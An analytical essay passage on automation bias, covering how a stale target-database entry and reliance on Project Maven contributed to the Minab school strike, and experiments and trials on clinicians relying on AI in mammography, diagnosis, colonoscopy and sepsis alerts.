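Most of what is known about the targeting process behind the strike comes from people who spoke anonymously. More than two dozen current and former officials talked to Bloomberg, and Cohen relied on three sources for the state of the investigation. The sources agree that the problem began with an old record.

The military's main target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, according to The Decoder, and in 2020 government auditors reported long-standing deficiencies. MIDB listed the Minab site as an IRGC facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded the change in a tool that wasn't connected to the database. Analysts reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry.

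The Decoder attributes the story of the note to the Los Angeles Times, and NDTV attributes it to Bloomberg. The two accounts are probably not independent, because the Los Angeles Times article includes a reply that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) gave to Bloomberg. The New York Times reported that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school, but images from about 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch. The images may have been older than reported, or they may have shown the building and nobody recognised it as a school.

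The most serious claim, reported by Cohen, is that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and approved the strikes. Two sources said that the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school. If so, the commanders bypassed the warnings out of haste, not the alert fatigue that comes from repeated false alarms. Cohen's description doesn't make clear whether any warning named the Minab site or all of them concerned Iranian targets in general. A general warning would have given commanders a reason to recheck the whole target list, which was the work they had least time for.

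The haste came from the order for an overwhelming first assault. Officials told Bloomberg that diplomatic talks had collapsed shortly before the operation, which left planners only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. NDTV quotes Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, who argued that the United States chose when to start this campaign, whereas soldiers under attack may have no time to check.

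The Pentagon also had few people left whose job was to look for civilians. It had hired about 166 people under a 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm (Crootof, 2026, *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*). The plan called for analysts to map where civilians were before an attack (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut the staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20, and CENTCOM's team shrank from ten people to one. Allam dates the end of the programme to 2025, while Military Times places the staff cuts in February 2026. Officials said that no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site. It is uncertain whether the old team would have found the school, because the rules did not require such a review and even ten people might not have reviewed all 1,000 sites on the list within days.

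The site was listed in Maven under its old classification and was among the recommended targets for the first day. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then reviewed it. According to The New Indian Express, investigators found that confidence in the classification stayed high throughout.

That confidence meant little if every reviewer based it on the same database entry. Suppose each of five reviewers has an even chance of noticing a wrong classification. If they check independently, the error gets past all five about 3% of the time. If they all read only the same entry, they all catch the error or all miss it, so it gets past them half the time. The two Patriot batteries that reported the same false missile in 2003 had a similar problem.

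### The unpublished investigation

The military normally assesses the damage from a notable strike in three stages. Analysts completed the first two within a week of the Minab strike, and their findings indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, DIA analysts usually review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen reports that nobody had ordered this stage by early July. One US official said that a separate Pentagon investigation was supposed to replace it, but a source told Cohen that both could have run at the same time.

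A general from outside CENTCOM ran the separate investigation and submitted a first version of his findings in April. CENTCOM then kept the report and let only a few officers see the interviews with those involved. According to Cohen's sources, commanders were still choosing targets in Iran and could have used the information to avoid further mistakes. The official who defended the delay said that the failures went back years and needed more study.

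In mid-October, advisers to Hegseth were planning to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The report does not appear to have come out since. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes a different report on the war, which surfaced after the elections and concerns an Iranian attack that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait.

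Congress may force the Pentagon to release the Minab findings. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, and a Senate draft has similar language. The House deadline may not achieve much by itself, because the 30 days would start only when the investigation was complete. For months, officials described the investigation as all but complete while the Pentagon still called it ongoing.

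### Whether people or software were at fault

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that some CENTCOM personnel relied too much on Maven. These personnel had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why they expected this. Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for detecting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but that people who use such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract says.

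The former officials who spoke to Albergotti in March blamed the people who compile target lists. They said analysts overlooked changes in the satellite images and either missed public information about the school or failed to put it in the database. Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made this error, since it can take in far more information and a simple internet search might have been enough. Officials had told the New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. These judgements came within three weeks of the strike, and Gizmodo, summarising the same New York Times report, notes that investigators did not yet fully understand how the wrong information had got through.

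Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, also blames people, but for a different failure. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for not verifying its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

Crootof, a law professor, blames the Pentagon as an institution. She argues that it used a deeply flawed process for choosing targets and had abolished the staff and policies meant to prevent such mistakes. In her view, adding a person's approval would not solve the problem, because people tend to defer to machines. Her example of the Vincennes is weak, since the cause of that disaster is disputed. Better support comes from a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents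 in Afghanistan. The armed forces were making this kind of mistake long before they had Maven.

Most of these claims can be true together. Albergotti's sources explain how the false record arose, and Bloomberg's officials explain one reason nobody caught it. Crootof explains why the institution left so much to chance. Palantir's denial is also consistent with the charge of over-reliance. If the company never undertook to check the age of the data, staff who took the absence of a warning as reassurance were relying on the software for a check it was not meant to make. That is a form of automation bias, and it can happen even when the software works as specified.

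Some of the accounts conflict. "Humans, not AI" is too strong if the Pentagon's investigators did list over-reliance on AI among the causes, as Bloomberg reports. NDTV's headline, which attributes the strike to an AI "kill chain", overstates AI's role, since there is no evidence that software classified the school as military or decided to attack it. Cohen's report is also hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone was waiting for Maven. If commanders bypassed warnings about old data, at least some people knew of the problem. Perhaps the commanders knew and the staff below them did not, or the commanders thought Maven would catch whatever mattered. The unpublished interviews might settle this.

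Even if Maven had no part in the error, it may have made the error more likely to kill someone. It reduced hours of work to minutes, so planners could process far more targets. If one in 1,000 database entries wrongly marks a civilian building as military, a force that strikes 50 targets in a day will probably hit none of these buildings, while one that strikes 1,000 should expect to hit one. To keep the number of mistaken strikes constant, the military would have had to improve its checks as fast as it increased its pace, but according to the officials, it had cut them.

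### The checks added to Maven

Palantir has since built tools for Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target. According to one of Bloomberg's sources, they look for anything that would disqualify the target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. By building them, Palantir did not concede that the earlier version was defective, but it gave Maven much of the checking role that some staff believed the software already had.

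No test results for the new tools are public, so how well they work is unknown. They would have caught the error at Minab only if they could read the 2019 note or sources from outside the military. According to The Decoder, at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the main target database. Some targeting experts also want an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps, with anomalies sent to a person for review.

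The new tools could also encourage the habit that officials described in Bloomberg's reporting. Staff now have good reason to expect a warning when the data are stale, so they may be more likely to treat a target without a warning as safe to strike. To find out whether this is happening, the Pentagon could put known errors into training exercises and record how often the software flags them and how often reviewers catch the ones it misses.

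### Somalia before and after Maven

One strike cannot show whether Maven makes American targeting better or worse overall. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, studied Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's computer vision in December 2017. Shabibi published the analysis with Airwars and in The Intercept in November 2026, and found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Intercept article, gives the figures in the first three rows below. The last row follows from them.

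| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about 9 in 64 to somewhat over 30 in 153, but with numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

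Looser rules on strikes, rather than Maven, could also explain the rise. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". This removed a rule that required near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill non-combatants, according to The Intercept (2020). Strikes surged the next month. Amnesty International counted 34 between the declaration and the end of 2017, according to a news agency report on SpaceWar. Airwars may count strikes differently, but on these figures about half of the strikes in the "before" period came in its last nine months, under the looser rules.

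Faster targeting with Maven may still have contributed to the increase in strikes, from about 45 a year after the declaration to about 76 a year once Maven was in use. Maven may also have made each strike safer than it would otherwise have been under the new rules. Comparing the years before and after cannot separate these possibilities, because the rules and the software changed within a few months of each other. Researchers would need to compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi accepts that this makes firm conclusions nearly impossible.

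Maven's contribution is known in one case, the 2019 raid in Syria that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that the American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. According to Shabibi, the three men inside were farm labourers on their way home. The attack killed two of them, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but somebody still had to judge whether the people in it were a threat. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

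## Doctors who read images and make diagnoses with AI

Medical researchers can compare decisions made with and without AI, which outsiders cannot do for military targeting. They can show doctors the same scan with and without AI advice and check their answers against the true diagnosis. They can also plant errors in the advice and count how many doctors notice. In such experiments, doctors often follow wrong advice. But in large trials with real patients, doctors who work with AI find more cancers and precancerous growths than doctors who don't.

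### Mammograms with planted errors

Radiologists grade mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, on a scale called BI-RADS. The grade is not a diagnosis, but it helps doctors decide on the next steps in a woman's care. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with what looked like a new AI product, but the researchers controlled its suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The display included a heatmap, a coloured overlay of the supposed analysis. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), gives the size of each group.

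| Experience | Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups scored almost the same when the suggestions were right, and experience made a clear difference only when the suggestions were wrong. Even then, the very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, chose the wrong grade more than half the time. The inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggested grade that was too high, which can send a healthy woman for more tests.

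On these figures, the inexperienced group graded about 62% of the 40 test mammograms correctly and the very experienced group about 71%. The fake product was right on 28 of the 40 (70%), so most of the radiologists would have done better by copying it every time.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, warns against applying these percentages to real clinics. Twelve of the 40 suggestions were wrong, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. If only one suggestion in 20 had been wrong, the inexperienced group would have scored about 77%, assuming they followed wrong suggestions as readily as before. They might have followed them more readily, since people check a reliable product less. The percentages also compare wrong advice with right advice rather than no advice, so part of the gap may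 come from right advice raising scores.

Two smaller experiments do include readings without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 when they read the same scans without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. Experience seems to have fully protected them here, though 30 readings per group are too few to be sure.

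The other experiment, which Sánchez describes, tested what happens when the AI overlooks something. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The readers seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as a sign that nothing was there, much as some Maven users expected the software to flag old intelligence. The researchers chose many cases that the AI got wrong, so the result does not show how often misses occur.

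It is not clear that doctors defer to machines more than to people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians were given the same wrong advice, supposedly from either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* suggests the opposite. In that study, a second reader checked an opinion from either an AI or a colleague. When the opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it had come from the AI. The AI arrangement was still less accurate overall, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI gave the second reader more false alarms to deal with. However, a program can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that installs it, whereas colleagues make different mistakes.

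### Faulty advice from a language model

When an AI marks a spot on an image, the doctor can inspect that spot. A language model produces a whole diagnosis in fluent prose, and Sánchez suggests that checking it takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis unaided.

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan ran a randomised trial of how well doctors diagnose when some of a language model's recommendations are wrong, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to judge their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o along with the usual medical references. Half of the physicians had access to the model's unaltered recommendations, and the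 other half to a set in which the researchers had put errors into three of the six. The trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

Three reviewers scored the reasoning in each answer without knowing which group the physician was in. Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average and those with faulty advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The preferred diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with faulty advice.

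The effect of each faulty recommendation was probably larger than 14 points. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the difference on the other three must have averaged about 28 points. Also, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The physicians had over 12 minutes per case, while the Patriot crew had a minute to decide.

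Twenty hours of training did not protect the physicians in this trial from faulty AI advice. Training may still have helped, but every participant had received it, so the trial could not measure its effect. The trial also had no group without AI, so it does not show whether physicians given faulty advice did worse than they would have alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals that made this comparison. Correct AI advice helped them greatly, while incorrect advice reduced their accuracy to significantly below their level without AI.

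A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used the same set-up with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and 72 AI-trained physicians. All of them could consult recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases, and half also saw cues about how reliable each recommendation was. The group with cues scored 7.6 points higher. This only partly replicates the earlier result, because no group had error-free advice and the harm from the errors therefore cannot be measured directly. But the difference suggests that physicians without cues missed some of the errors, since the cues would otherwise have had little to add.

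Doctors may not realise that an AI system is wrong even when they see the results. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues, in which an AI sorted patients with an invented disease into those highly sensitive to a treatment and those less sensitive. The sorting was wrong, because the treatment worked equally well in both groups in one experiment and did not work at all in the other. The doctors saw the results but still judged the treatment highly effective for the patients whom the AI had labelled sensitive. Viñas attributes this partly to a general tendency to see causes where there are none. The AI also recommended more doses for those patients, so the doctors may have seen more recoveries after treatment in that group and credited the drug.

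Doctors can also fail to use good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave physicians difficult written cases and let half the physicians use GPT-4 as well as conventional references. According to Sánchez's summary of the trial, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians may have asked the model poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they tested neither explanation. If the physicians did dismiss correct suggestions, they under-relied on the model and lost most of the benefit it could have given them.

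### Colonoscopy and the loss of unaided skill

All these experiments measure what doctors do while the AI is there, but deskilling appears only when it is switched off. The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. One of the doctor's main tasks is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and a higher rate means fewer patients later develop or die of bowel cancer.

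AI that marks suspicious growths on the video raises this rate. Sánchez reports two randomised trials, in which it rose from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. In the first trial, most of the extra adenomas were small. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that doctors with AI also remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, whose removal does not prevent cancer.

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from the three months before four Polish centres introduced AI with those from the three months after. It included only colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, and all 19 doctors were experienced. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. Given the number of patients, the true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

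The obvious reading is that the doctors had come to depend on the AI, but this was an observational study, and Budzyń and colleagues did not decide at random who would be exposed to AI. Several other things could have changed between the two periods:

- The patients in the later months may have been less likely to have adenomas, for example because they were younger. Researchers call this a change in case mix.
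- Detection may have been drifting down already or may vary with the season, and three months on each side are too short to tell.
- The doctors may have been busier after the change, and a hurried examination finds less. The fall from 795 to 648 examinations does not rule this out, because it leaves out the examinations with AI.

Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after exposure to AI. But adjustment only accounts for factors that researchers have recorded. A comparison with similar centres that had not introduced AI over the same six months would have been more convincing.

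Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. A doctor used to seeing a marker appear may search less carefully when there is none, and might go back to searching carefully after a few weeks. Researchers would have to follow the same doctors through a longer period without AI to distinguish a lapse in attention from a lasting loss of skill. Sánchez therefore treats the study as an early signal.

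Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found the opposite for beginners. Doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on their own than doctors who had trained without it. The study included only six doctors, so differences between them, rather than the training, could explain the result. Both findings could still be right, because the markers might teach beginners what to look for, whereas experts have little to learn from them and could lose the habit of searching.

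The Polish loss is smaller than the gains in the trials, so a clinic could suffer this loss and still find more adenomas in total. Suppose AI raises the detection rate by 14 percentage points when it is on, the larger of the two trial effects, and doctors who have grown used to it lose 6 points when it is off. The clinic then has a net gain if it uses AI in more than about 30% of its colonoscopies. With the smaller gain of 9 points, the threshold is about 40%. These figures combine results from different countries, and *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that recent studies of everyday use have questioned whether AI helps as much as it did in the trials. Even if the clinic gains overall, patients examined while the system is down are worse off, because their doctors detect adenomas at the lower rate.

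### The MASAI screening trial

The largest test of doctors working with AI took place in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. In the trial, called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to this arrangement and 52,872 to standard double reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

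*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results in January. It added the missing outcome, the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that come to light between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. A screening method could find more harmless tumours while missing more dangerous ones, and the number of interval cancers would show this. The table combines the final results with an earlier analysis of detection and workload, as Sánchez reports them.

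| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Number of readings by radiologists | 44% lower | |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with little more than half the reading, and they did not wrongly recall more healthy women. The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the uncertainty ranges from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore showed that using AI was not meaningfully worse on this measure. It was too small to show that using AI was better, as Gommers acknowledged in a comment quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

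Screening with AI found roughly 75 more cancers than standard reading, but led to only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional tumours would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. The next screening round would presumably have found some of them at a later stage, when they are harder to treat. Others may never have harmed the woman. The trial measured neither such overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer, and detecting a harmless tumour raises its sensitivity figure.

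MASAI compared two ways of organising the whole screening process, so its main results do not show how often radiologists caught the software's mistakes. The riskiest cases are cancers with a low score, because one radiologist looks at them instead of two. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* gives a rough idea of how common these are. In Norwegian screening data, the software version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. The other 13% would have gone to a single reader under the Swedish rule.

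If the low score or the lack of a mark reassured that reader, she might miss a cancer that two unaided readers would have found. The British eye-tracking experiment suggests that this can happen. In MASAI, any such losses were too small to clearly raise the number of interval cancers, since the software directed attention to other cancers that people would have missed. The trial's analyses do not cover how well the radiologists read without AI afterwards, so the trial is not evidence against the Polish finding.

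### Better on average, worse when the AI is wrong

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measures both effects in the same doctors. In the study, 46 doctors in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After answering each question alone, they saw the answer from CORA, a language-model system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. The researchers did not plant any errors, so the wrong answers were CORA's own.

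Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 doctors, 37 improved and only one got worse. But readers can use the published counts to separate the questions CORA answered correctly from those it got wrong.

| | Decisions | Doctor right before seeing CORA's answer | Doctor right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| CORA wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
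| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

The doctors gained 104 correct answers where CORA was right and lost 17 where it was wrong. Their accuracy rose by 16 percentage points in the cases CORA got right and fell by slightly more, 18 points, in the cases it got wrong. Their average accuracy still rose a lot because CORA was right seven times as often as it was wrong.

A team's average accuracy can therefore rise while its doctors get worse at catching the AI's errors. The average rises whenever *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*l*, where *p* is again the share of cases in which the AI is right, *g* is the gain in the doctors' accuracy on those cases, and *l* is the loss on the rest. With the gain and loss that Chanda and colleagues observed, advice from CORA would improve the average if CORA were right in more than about 53% of cases. A hospital that tracks only the average would see an improvement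 in almost any realistic case. It would not notice that its doctors caught fewer errors until it treated a group of patients, perhaps with a rare disease, for whom the AI was usually wrong.

CORA alone would have scored 87.5% on the exam questions, better than the doctors did with its help. The doctors, who had the final say, got 31 questions right that CORA got wrong, but got 67 wrong that it got right. This result is a weak argument for leaving doctors out of real decisions, because patients can tell them things that no exam question contains, and some errors do far more harm than others.

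Doctors seem to have given way to CORA's wrong answers much more often when they thought a citation supported them. Among doctors who had first answered correctly and then saw a wrong answer from CORA, those who thought no citation supported it kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%). Those who thought at least one did kept theirs in 8 of 23 (34.8%). However, Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random. A doctor who was already unsure of her answer may have judged the citations more generously, and the questions on which a wrong answer seemed well sourced may have been harder. The numbers are also small. It is still plausible that citations can lead doctors to accept wrong answers, because they were usually a good guide. When most of the doctors who rated a question found support for CORA's answer, it was right 93% of the time.

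The measured rate of over-reliance also depends on the denominator. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with and without an AI model. They were less accurate with AI in 32 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 of these they had adopted the model's error. Those 12 are 0.2% of all observations, but 10% of the 120 in which the model was wrong. Even 10% is far better than the result in the mammography experiment, perhaps because these pathologists could recognise an error in the tissue more easily. With a model that is wrong so rarely, a laboratory would have to check about 2,200 readings against the true diagnosis to find 50 that tested whether its own staff adopt the model's errors.

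## Sepsis alerts and aircraft collision avoidance: warnings that users reject or accept

The doctors in those experiments mostly went wrong by accepting bad advice. With warning systems on hospital wards, staff have often done the opposite and stopped responding. This happened with a widely used alarm for sepsis, a condition in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. Users did come to accept another sepsis alarm, as well as a system that takes the controls of a fighter jet to keep it from hitting the ground.

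Hospitals have good reason to want a sepsis alarm, because doctors find sepsis hard to recognise while it is developing, and they miss cases. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) puts adult hospital stays for sepsis in the United States at 1.7 million a year, and cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

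More than half of American hospitals and health systems use patient-record software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals installed it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The table below is calculated from the paper's counts.

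| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all stays but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases. Of the 6,971 flagged patients, 843 (12%) had sepsis, so a clinician had to check about eight flagged patients to find one case. A clinician checking patients at random would have found one case in every 15. A patient with no alert still had a 5% chance of having sepsis.

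Staff often learned nothing new even from the true alerts. Only 183 of the 843 correctly flagged patients had not received antibiotics in time, so clinicians had to check about 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment an alert could have sped up.

These figures count each patient once, but a patient's score can pass the threshold repeatedly. According to the Patient Safety Solutions newsletter, Wong and colleagues calculated that clinicians who responded to every alert, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, would have to make 109 checks for each case of sepsis.

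Epic had reported much better results, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, whereas the Michigan test found 0.63. The AUC, the usual measure for such models, is the chance that a random patient with the condition gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so random guessing would give 0.5. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified cases from billing records and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh objected to this definition, which he considered of little importance to patients, but did not say that Epic's analysis was wrong.

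Later tests support this explanation. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the model's performance fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. If, as seems likely, these percentages are AUC values, the last is barely better than chance. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered about 146,000 visits to two county emergency departments. Over a six-hour window, the model caught 15% of sepsis cases with a median warning time of zero minutes, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct.

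Results also differed a lot between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, published in June 2026, gives a range from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The Michigan figures therefore do not represent every hospital that used the model.

### How false alerts wear people down

The Michigan figures show how alert fatigue can set in. When only 12% of alerts are correct, a nurse who checks her first five flagged patients has a slightly better than even chance of finding no sepsis. Each check takes her away from other patients who need her. She learns that most alerts are false, and because she can't tell which are true, she responds more slowly to all of them.

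She has drawn a conclusion from experience, and it may be right about most of the alerts she sees. The commanders before the Minab strike, by contrast, reportedly bypassed warnings in a hurry.

Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to Mirugwe, citing another study. Mirugwe blames both workload and the model. Such low rates are not unusual. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that users of most clinical alert systems respond to 6–45% of alerts, unless the hospital assigns dedicated staff to handle the alerts.

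### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a more flexible statistical method, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new version had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 and did better than the old one at every site.

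To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set the threshold at each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At that setting, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. Clinicians would have to check 4 to 8 flagged patients to find each case, roughly half the 7 to 14 needed with the old version.

| New version, set to catch 60% of cases | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
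|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score that triggers an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The third row, which counts repeated alerts on the same patient, shows why staff may notice little improvement. A nurse who responds to every alert would still look at 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours. A hospital can silence further alerts on a patient for, say, eight hours after the first. That reduces interruptions but can't make any single alert more likely to be right.

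The first row shows the risk of copying another hospital's settings. A threshold of 37 caught 60% of cases at Emory in Georgia, but in the researchers' analysis Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share. The last row covers patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. The researchers excluded these patients because Epic advises against using the scores at that stage. In practice the model gives no reliable warning for them, and they made up almost a third of the cases at Michigan.

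Wong and colleagues acknowledge that an alert can appear correct because of how doctors respond to it. Their definition of sepsis requires a body-fluid culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. They found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the switch, which suggests the effect was small. They did not measure whether fewer patients died.

By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the old one. Staff there may have stopped responding to its alerts long ago. An organisation accepts a system by buying and installing it, but the people on the wards decide separately whether to use it.

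### How TREWS won its users over

Johns Hopkins University developed another alarm, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). Like Epic's model, it searches patient records for signs of sepsis. When it raises an alert, a doctor or other qualified clinician can open a page that shows the reasons for the alert, and can record whether the patient has sepsis.

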